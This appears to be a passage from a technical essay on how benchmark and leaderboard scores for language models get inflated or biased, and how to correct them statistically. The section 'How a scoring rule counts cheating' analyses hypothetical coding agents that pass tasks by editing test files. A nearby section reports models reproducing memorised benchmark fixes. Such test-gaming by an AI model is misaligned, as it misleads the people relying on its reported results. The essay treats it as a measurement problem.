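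The formal guarantee requires far more data than ordinary benchmarks contain. For 100 candidates, an accuracy of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 5.5 million holdout items per unit of budget. A fixed list of 100 candidates would need about 1,700 items for the same accuracy. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants from the proof for direct use. Their own experiment used looser settings with 10,000 items, so a developer who copies those settings is relying on simulations rather than the theorem.

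### The Ladder

A competition leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. It only needs to show how good each team's best submission is. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, takes advantage of this. It keeps the best score it has released to a team and handles each new submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the released best by more than a step size η, it releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η, and that becomes the new best.
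3. Otherwise it shows the old best again.

With a step of 2 points, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions the team makes. All the other submissions reveal only that they were not clear improvements. The number of possible histories is therefore far below 2ᵏ, and the error is roughly

η + √( log(k/η) / (ηn) )

A smaller step tracks progress more finely but reveals more about the test set. The best step size gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even for submissions fixed in advance.

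This bound is also loose in practice. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 questions, it allows an error of more than 20 points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did better in simulations, where Blum and Hardt ran the coin-tossing attack against both it and an ordinary leaderboard, with 4,000 hidden labels. They used a version of the Ladder that needs no chosen step size and releases a new score only if it improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. The ordinary leaderboard's estimate became strongly biased as submissions accumulated. The Ladder's estimate stayed within the error expected from the luckiest of k random guesses, because each success raises the score to beat and makes another lucky success less likely.

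They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle's system, with a few swaps in the top ten. Participants had barely overfitted in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants but doesn't show that they needed it.

The guarantee for a team also assumes that the team has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that applies the rule internally would have to treat all its engineers as one participant, because they share what they learn.

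### Rebuilt test sets and old competitions

Researchers have reused some image-recognition benchmarks for a decade, so scores on them should be badly inflated if the worst case were typical. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two of the most popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, then retested models from about a decade of research.

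Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new ImageNet images. The new sets were large enough to rule out sampling noise, which left two possible causes: the models had adapted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If adaptation were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had more earlier scores to learn from. The opposite happened:

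new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

with accuracies in percent. A gain of 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. The strongest model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern image networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also found that they could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

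This is good evidence that a decade of reuse did not produce false progress, but weaker evidence that reuse had no effect. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the result would look just like the effect of a harder test. A harder test also spreads out scores that were crowded near 100%, which could hide a small amount of adaptation to the reused test.

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching two test sets by dividing one test set into two parts. Participants see scores on the first part throughout the competition, and Kaggle uses the second part once, for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the rankings on the two parts in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

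### Why reuse often does less harm than it could

The worst case requires candidates with lucky successes on different questions, which someone can then combine. But real models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar in this way, and showed in theory and in experiments that the similarity lets people reuse a test set more times before its scores become misleading. As with paired comparisons, if two models give the same result on 85% of questions, only the other 15% can give one a lucky lead. The models could still differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy, so similarity doesn't prevent real progress. High accuracy also helps, because a model that is nearly always right has few questions left to get right by luck.

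Developers' habits may also protect them. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. Many small changes that failed to help have no effect on the final system.

These explanations apply less well to automated prompt search. A program can test thousands of prompts, act on score differences of a single question, and combine the changes that seemed to help. But the prompts may all behave alike, as in the study of prompt selection described earlier, where over 100 prompts were equivalent to only a few independent draws. How much reuse inflates scores therefore depends on both the search program and the variety of prompts it produces, and the results from image recognition aren't enough to determine it.

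### A test on fine-tuned language models

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly for one common kind of tuning. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, including three language tasks from the GLUE collection. For each of eight pretrained language models, they did the following 30 times per task:

1. They drew new training, validation and test sets from the available data.
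2. They picked 30 random combinations of learning rate, number of epochs, seed and other settings, and fine-tuned a model with each.
3. They selected one model by its validation score and one by its test score.
4. They subtracted the first model's test score from the second's.

The difference is the advantage gained by looking at the test set. It can't be negative, because the second model is chosen for having the highest test score. It is zero when both rules choose the same model, which happened in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The language models were also easier to overfit, since about three combinations of settings were enough for a statistically significant advantage on MRPC, compared with about 13 on CIFAR-10.

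Fregonara and colleagues compared the inflation with the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs. On CIFAR-10 and a simpler image-style task, the inflation was about half a standard deviation. On MRPC it was about one standard deviation, ranging up to 1.13. Tuning all the models on the test set barely changed their order. The team concludes that researchers should feel free to report such tuning openly, but warns that a model tuned on the test set has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

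Although they call the effect adaptive overfitting, they chose all the settings at random, without using earlier scores. The experiment therefore measures the effect of selecting from a list, and gives little evidence about searches that use earlier scores to choose the next settings. The language models were small, with 12 to 142 million parameters. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tunes a few settings on the test set will usually pick a reasonable model and report a score that is somewhat too high. A comparison between models is more likely to be wrong when many more settings were tried for one of them than for the others.

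### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes this complaint about Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates an Arena Score from the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual chess-style scale, a model that leads another by 100 points would win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

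Model providers could test unreleased variants on the site under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and publish only the one they chose. In battles collected between January and March 2025, the study's researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards, had 43 when the separate leaderboard for image tasks was included.

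Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, since new users keep bringing new prompts. The problem is closer to the winner's curse, because a provider that tests many variants can publish the one with the luckiest score. To estimate the gain, the researchers simulated variants with an average true score of 1200 and recorded the highest measured score. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

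In a small test on the live site, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Private testing also gives developers Arena data. By the paper's estimates, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's fine-tuning mix, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark that correlates closely with Arena rankings, rose by up to 112% in relative terms, but the model gained little on other tasks. Training on this data goes beyond selection because the model learns what Arena's users ask and like.

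### The operators' reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued, correctly, that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ, which they had chosen arbitrarily. By the formula for the highest of N draws, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between scores, while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires only about 27. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

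LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* are partly measuring different things. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure is close to what luck alone would produce. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also lets the variants differ in true strength, so part of its gain comes from finding a better model, and new votes would confirm that part. LMArena considers it legitimate because a benchmark should, in its view, help providers find their best model. But a provider who can test 27 variants still has an advantage over one who tests a single model, and the ranking doesn't show it.

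LMArena also objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Their scores differed by 17 points, which is only about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But a provider can publish the higher score whether or not the difference is significant. With errors of this size, the higher of two identical copies' scores would be about 6 points too high on average.

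The operators replied that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024. They also rejected the 112% figure as evidence about their site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

They did promise that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the winner's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) drops the threshold of ten and marks the score of any model tested privately before release as preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, without giving a number. This is the fresh-test remedy for the winner's curse, and it works if the site computes the final score from the new votes alone. If the site pools them with the old votes, as the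 promise of additional votes might suggest, the inflation from luck shrinks but does not disappear.

New votes help only if they go to the model that people can use. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the publicly released version to the site. By April 2026, the site had been renamed Arena, and its rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required providers who list a model before its release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it differs. Once the test of a public model has begun, the provider can't stop it or prevent the score from appearing.

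A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows providers to test multiple private variants, withdraw them and see the results in private, and still doesn't require them to publish how many they tried.

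## Bias that favours some candidates over others

Fresh questions remove the luck from a winner's score, but they don't remove bias. How much this matters for the choice depends on how far the bias differs between candidates. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, study companies that must assign a language model to each kind of work, and they measure the difference by the spread of the bias:

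η = largest bias of any candidate − smallest bias of any candidate

A bias that is the same for every candidate has a spread of zero. If noise is negligible, the spread limits the true performance that a developer can lose by picking the top scorer:

regret ≤ η − (the winner's lead over the runner-up)

A winner whose lead exceeds η must therefore be the best candidate.

The order can still be right when the spread is large. In the earlier example, the verifier scored a candidate with a true accuracy of 40% 14 points too high and one with a true accuracy of 90% 6 points too low. That is a spread of 20 points, but the better candidate still came first. The order goes wrong only when bias favours a weaker candidate over a stronger one by more than the true gap between them.

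### Prior exposure to a task

A model trained on data that closely resembles a benchmark can outscore a better model that wasn't. Whether this counts as bias depends on the decision. The advantage is real if the developer will deploy the model as it is and the benchmark resembles the real work. It may disappear if the developer will fine-tune the chosen model on the task first, since any candidate would then get similar training.

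In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how rankings change when every model gets equal practice. They ranked 61 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters twice on each of 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The first ranking used the models as released. For the second, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, tried three learning rates, and retested the checkpoint with the best validation score.

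They compared rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Benchmarks compared | Average τ, direct testing | Average τ, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open with each of the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
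| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means two benchmarks rank 76% of the model pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Under direct testing, even two mathematics benchmarks ranked nearly a quarter of the model pairs differently, so choosing a benchmark on the right subject wasn't enough.

Fine-tuning changed some models' rankings substantially. On the factual questions of NQ-Open, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th when tested directly, one place below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 14th and the GPT-2 model ranked 57th. A developer using direct scores to choose a model to fine-tune would have discarded a strong candidate.

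The study's models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so part of the agreement after fine-tuning probably comes from large models beating small ones. Developers choosing between models of similar size would probably see less agreement. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Many benchmarks no longer come with training questions, and some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult.

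Developers can use a check that takes less compute when the candidates are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted general text written after the models' release. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so a developer could use it to make a shortlist. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

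### Tests that reject right answers

A defective test doesn't necessarily favour any candidate. If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks reject every solution but are otherwise typical, every score falls by a fifth of its value, which narrows the gaps between candidates without changing their order. The order can change if defective tasks let some candidates pass for reasons unrelated to skill.

Two audits of coding benchmarks found many such tasks. The first, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description did not mention, such as a function with a particular name. In another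 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

The second, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The percentages from the two audits are easy to confuse because they have different denominators:

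| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | Judged defective | Share of reviewed tasks | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

The last column assumes that every task outside the close review is sound. This is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, because an audit of tasks that a model fails will find overly strict tests but miss most of the overly lenient ones.

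Strict tests favour models that have already seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify, and in its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

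Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are defective. Model A solves 80% of the 418 sound tasks and none of the defective ones, so it scores 66.9%. Model B solves 78% of the sound tasks but also passes 31 defective ones using memorised solutions, so it scores 71.4%. B leads by 4.5 points even though A is better at programming.

Defects can also raise scores. Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every solution. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Neither audit reports how the models would rank without the defective tasks, so they don't show that any particular ranking was wrong. A developer who has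 task-level results can check a ranking by removing those tasks and recalculating the scores.

### How a scoring rule counts cheating

Even with sound tests, someone has to decide how to score an attempt that passes by cheating, for example by editing the test file. Suppose two coding agents each make 100 attempts. Agent A succeeds honestly 60 times, fails 38 times and cheats twice. Agent B succeeds honestly 50 times, fails 20 times and cheats 30 times.

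| How cheating attempts count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| As successes | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| Left out | 61.2% | 71.4% |

The choice of rule for scoring cheating hardly affects A's score but changes B's by 30 points, enough to reverse the order. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that B would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If B cheats mainly when it is stuck, this overstates its ability. The results show only that B could have solved between 50% and 80% of the tasks honestly, which isn't enough to determine which agent is more capable. Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice for someone deploying an agent without supervision. Reporting all three scores lets readers with other purposes choose their own rule.

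### Position and length

A judge that compares two answers may have position bias, meaning that its verdict depends on which answer comes first. Khosravi and Huo had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, judge pairs of answers from LMArena in both orders with the models' names hidden. Swapping the answers changed the verdict in 33.5% of the 19,368 comparisons with usable verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B, an even smaller judge, it changed the verdict in 46.1% of a subset of 275 comparisons.

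Position bias favours a particular candidate only if it appears in the better position more often than its rivals. Putting the answers in random order turns most of the bias into noise. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes more of it, but requires twice as many judgments. On LMArena, this averaging barely reduced the differences in bias between models. The spread of GPT-4o mini's bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.336 across types of work, and averaging over both orders reduced it only to 0.330. A judge can therefore be very sensitive to position even when its bias towards particular models has mostly other causes.

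Length is a more plausible cause, because some models habitually write longer answers than others. A judge with length bias overrates longer answers, so a wordy model may benefit on nearly every question. In the same data, GPT-4o mini's preference for the longer answer measured +0.243, where zero means no preference. The human voters' preference was +0.130, so only part of the judge's preference is an error. Qwen2.5-7B tended to favour shorter answers, so a wordy candidate could win under one judge and lose under the other.

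A common form of length adjustment adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model, the one behind the Arena Score:

log-odds( A beats B ) = θ_A − θ_B + β × (length of A − length of B)

Here θ is a candidate's strength at equal length, and β is the effect of length on the verdicts. Ranking candidates by θ removes this effect, but it also removes credit for answers that are longer because they contain more useful information. If human verdicts are available for the same comparisons, the developer can estimate β separately for people and for the judge, then subtract only the amount by which the judge's β exceeds the human β.

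Another way to separate length from quality is to compare answers that people rated equally correct. Khosravi and Huo did this with HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, and found that the judge's scores still varied with how wordy and complex the answers were.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own model's outputs higher than their quality justifies. If that model is also a candidate, it gets an advantage over the others. A high score alone doesn't prove self-preference, because the judge's model may really be the best, so someone else has to assess the same outputs for comparison.

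Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, did this at the payments company Visa. Five models each wrote descriptions of five levels of merchant risk. Each model then scored all five sets of descriptions from 0 to 10, repeating the scoring ten times. The measure was

deviation = judge's score for its own text − mean score that the other four judges gave that text

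Both terms concern the same text, so a model that writes well doesn't get a positive deviation for that reason alone. The results ran in both directions:

| Judge | Deviation on its own text |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 |

Subtracting a standard amount from every judge's score for itself would make some scores less accurate. Hiding the writers' names reduced the deviations in these scores by 25.8% on average but did not reverse any of them, so anonymity only partly controls the bias.

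A judge can also have a positive deviation because it gives every model high scores. To isolate self-preference, the developer can subtract the judge's average deviation on other models' texts from its deviation on its own texts. The other judges may be wrong too. When 26 payments experts scored the same texts, the language models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts', and the two judges with negative deviations came closest to the experts. So GPT-5.1's low score for its own texts may have been accurate. Each model wrote only one set of descriptions, so the individual figures may reflect those particular texts.

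On tasks with known answers, a developer can check for self-preference more directly by comparing how often the judge accepts wrong answers from its own model and from other models. If it accepts its own model's wrong answers more often, its specificity is lower for that candidate, which can reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example. The lower specificity misleads the developer whether the judge favours its own style or shares its model's misconceptions.

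The usual control is to use a judge from a different family, one whose developer and training lineage differ from every candidate's. This removes the most obvious source of favouritism, but the new judge has biases of its own. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea of having a second model check the first one's reasoning. They added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, then had a reviewer model read Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning and give the final answer.

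When the hint was the user's own opinion, Qwen2.5-72B alone was right 65.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.0% with GLM-5 as the reviewer but was 64.0% with GPT-4o. When the hint claimed that most people had chosen a certain answer, GPT-4o was the best reviewer, at 88.7%. Kimi-K2.5 got 87.5% of those questions right by itself but only 40.0% as a reviewer. The experiment shows that a reviewer from another family can be much worse than its own accuracy suggests, so choosing between judges requires testing them in the role they will have. The experiment did not test self-preference.

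### Favourite numbers

Judges that give numerical scores also tend to overuse certain numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. Each model rated translations and grammatical corrections from 0 to 9. After alignment, the scores clustered heavily around 8, even on datasets where human scores were distributed quite differently. The more the scores clustered, the less they tended to agree with human scores (a correlation of −0.60).

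A judge that gives one score too often mostly pulls candidates' scores together instead of favouring one candidate. If it gives 8 both to outputs that deserve 7 and to outputs that deserve 9, much of the difference between a mediocre candidate and a good one disappears. The ranking then depends on the few outputs that get other scores, so noise and the judge's other biases affect it more.

Sato and colleagues tried three controls. Raising the temperature spread the scores out but did not reliably improve agreement with people. The second control draws several scores for each output and averages them with weights

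weight of score y ∝ (how often y occurs in the human data) / (how often the judge gives y)

so that an overused 8 counts for less. This helped some judges and harmed others. For one model rating grammar, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Changing the scale worked best overall, but the best scale depended on the model and the task. On grammar, Mistral's correlation rose from 0.25 on the 0–9 scale to 0.33 on a 1–5 scale, while Qwen's fell slightly. A developer would have to compare scales on a sample with human scores. The models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from older generations, so current judges may behave differently.

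### When the score measures something else

A score can also accurately record the wrong outcome. Companies often record clicks, for example, when they care about whether people liked what they got. Khosravi and Huo measured the spread in bias for such a proxy using KuaiRand, a log from a video service that records both clicks and likes. They used eight groups of videos in place of models. Within each of eight types of traffic, they subtracted each group's like rate from its click rate and compared the gaps. Across the traffic types, the spread had a median of 0.128 and ranged from 0.095 to 0.173. The spread was 0.336 for the judge on LMArena, where the target was the human vote. The judge's bias ranged from −0.169 to +0.184 across the 48 language models there.

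These figures overstate the danger to the ranking, because part of the spread may be harmless. Clicks on KuaiRand were 36 times as common as likes. If every group's like rate were a thirty-sixth of its click rate, the spread would still be large, but clicks would rank the groups in the same order as likes. Similarly, a judge that makes many errors can pull all the models' win rates towards the middle without changing their order.

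In the KuaiRand results, clicks led to wrong choices. Even with perfectly comparable traffic, choosing by clicks lost about 2.0 likes per 1,000 requests compared with choosing by likes. Ignoring the scores and keeping the most-used group lost about 1.9. For LMArena, differences between models accounted for 53.4% of the judge's error, compared with about 13% in randomly shuffled data. The error therefore depends on the model, but this figure doesn't separate favouritism from harmless compression.

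A company's own records can contain another differential bias. If a program sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, the cheap model's average will look too good. Running both models on the same random sample of requests fixes this, but it doesn't remove bias in the evaluator. If the evaluator adds 3 points to every score for model A, the recorded scores will be the same as if the evaluator were fair and A were truly 3 points better, so collecting more scores can't distinguish the two cases. The developer needs the target outcome itself for at least some requests, such as careful human labels, which can also be used to correct the scores.

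Sometimes the choice is safe without this information. Khosravi and Huo give a test for a company that assigns models to several kinds of work under one spending limit:

1. The developer finds the best affordable assignment using the estimated scores.
2. The developer lowers the score of every chosen model by η/2 and raises the score of every rival by η/2, which is the worst case for the original choice.
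3. The developer finds the best affordable assignment again. If the original is still the best, no bias within the assumed spread could change the decision.

With a single kind of work and no price differences, this amounts to checking that the winner's lead is at least η.

The researchers applied the test to 210 cases built from recorded benchmark results, and only one passed at the spread measured for clicks, 0.128. The median case could tolerate a spread of 0.046 under a tight spending limit, which rules out many rivals on price, but only 0.003 under a loose one. The click spread was measured on videos rather than language models, though the LMArena judge's spread was larger. When a case fails the test, the two assignments differ for particular models on particular kinds of work, and those are the places to collect labels first.

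## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

A developer might have gold labels for 200 answers and a judge's verdicts on 5,000. The labels alone give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the candidate's accuracy. An estimate from the verdicts alone is less noisy, but the judge's errors bias it. Several statistical methods combine the two, using the labelled answers (the calibration set) to measure the judge's errors and the other verdicts to reduce the noise.

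### Working back from the raw pass rate

For a judge with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, the earlier formula for the expected raw pass rate is

s = (1 − Sp) + J × μ

The bias, s − μ, is therefore (1 − Sp) − (1 − J) × μ, which falls as true accuracy rises. The judge in the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it overstates the accuracy of candidates whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for those above 75%.

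Solving the formula for μ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

corrected accuracy = (s + Sp − 1) / J

If the judge passes 60% of a candidate's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

The formula divides by J, so it requires a judge that does better than chance. It can also give impossible values, such as a corrected accuracy of −5% for a raw rate of 27% with this judge, so Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method. This method uses the judge's error rates within the estimation and can treat groups of outputs separately if the judge is less reliable on some of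 them.

### How precise the corrected score is

The corrected score has noise from the judge's verdicts on the test answers and from the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. With n test answers, and a calibration set of m_R right and m_W wrong answers, its variance is approximately

[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − μ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_W + μ² × Se(1 − Se)/m_R ] / J²

Suppose the raw rate of 60% comes from 5,000 verdicts, and the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The raw rate has a standard error of 0.7 points, and its 95% interval, from 58.6% to 61.4%, excludes the true 50%. The corrected score has a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% interval from about 41% to 59%. Even an unlimited number of verdicts would only reduce its standard error to 4.6 points.

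If the rest of the formula stays the same, the variance is proportional to 1/J². Halving J therefore doubles the standard error, and the developer needs four times as much data to make up for it.

Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the point where the bias is zero. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. For six older models, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time but were 18 to 27 points wide.

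A correction based on very few labels can make the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal (both Se), the corrected score is less biased than the raw one once the calibration set has roughly 2Se/(2Se − 1)² labels. That is 3 labels for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 30 at 60%, and 110 at 55%. But less bias doesn't guarantee a smaller total error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 veterinary epidemiology study which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

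The developer could also ignore the judge and average the 200 labels. If they come from a random sample of the candidate's answers, the average has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity. When both are below about 85%, human labels alone are more precise at every level of true accuracy. When both are 90%, the corrected score is more precise for candidates with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%.

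### Which answers to label

Right and wrong answers don't contribute equally to the uncertainty. For a weak candidate, most of the answers are wrong, so an error in the specificity does more damage than an error in the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

m_W / m_R ≈ (1/s − 1) × √[ (1 − Sp) / (1 − Se) ]

The developer first labels a small pilot set, such as ten answers of each kind, to get the rough error rates the formula needs. For a candidate with a raw score of 42% and a true accuracy of 20%, the rule divides 200 labels into about 141 wrong answers and 59 right ones. With unlimited judge verdicts, the standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 for an even split. The rule assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are close to 1. This judge is weaker, and minimising the variance formula directly gives 172 wrong answers and 28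 right ones, with a standard error of 5.0 points.

Developers don't know which answers are wrong before labelling them. If they look for wrong answers only among the judge's rejections, they will miss the ones the judge accepted, and their estimate of its specificity will be too high. Using an existing collection of labelled answers avoids this problem, but works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on that collection as on the new candidate's answers.

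### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It starts from the average of the gold labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts:

PPI estimate = gold-label average + (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose people mark 52% of the 200 labelled answers as correct, and the judge passes 62% of them but 60% of the 5,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled answers seem to be slightly better than the rest, so PPI lowers the estimate from 52% to 50%. The judge's leniency raises both pass rates, so it cancels out in the difference between them. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the candidate's answers, the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes.

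A poor judge can still add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = gold-label average + λ × (unlabelled pass rate − labelled pass rate)

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. For m labels and n unlabelled answers, the weight that minimises the variance is

λ = [ n / (n + m) ] × μ(1 − μ)J / [ s(1 − s) ]

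The developer estimates λ from the data. In the example it is about 0.6, so the PPI++ estimate is 52 − 0.6 × 2, or 50.8%. As the judge gets closer to random guessing, J and λ both approach zero, and the PPI++ estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero.

Like the Rogan-Gladen estimator, these methods correct an average but leave individual verdicts unchanged, so they don't by themselves fix the rewards used in training.

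### Why PPI++ needs fewer labels

For a candidate with a true accuracy of 50%, 200 labels and 5,000 verdicts from the same judge, the variance formulas give these results:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.7 points |
| PPI | 3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the fact that about half of the 200 answers were right, which in a random sample is direct evidence of the candidate's accuracy.

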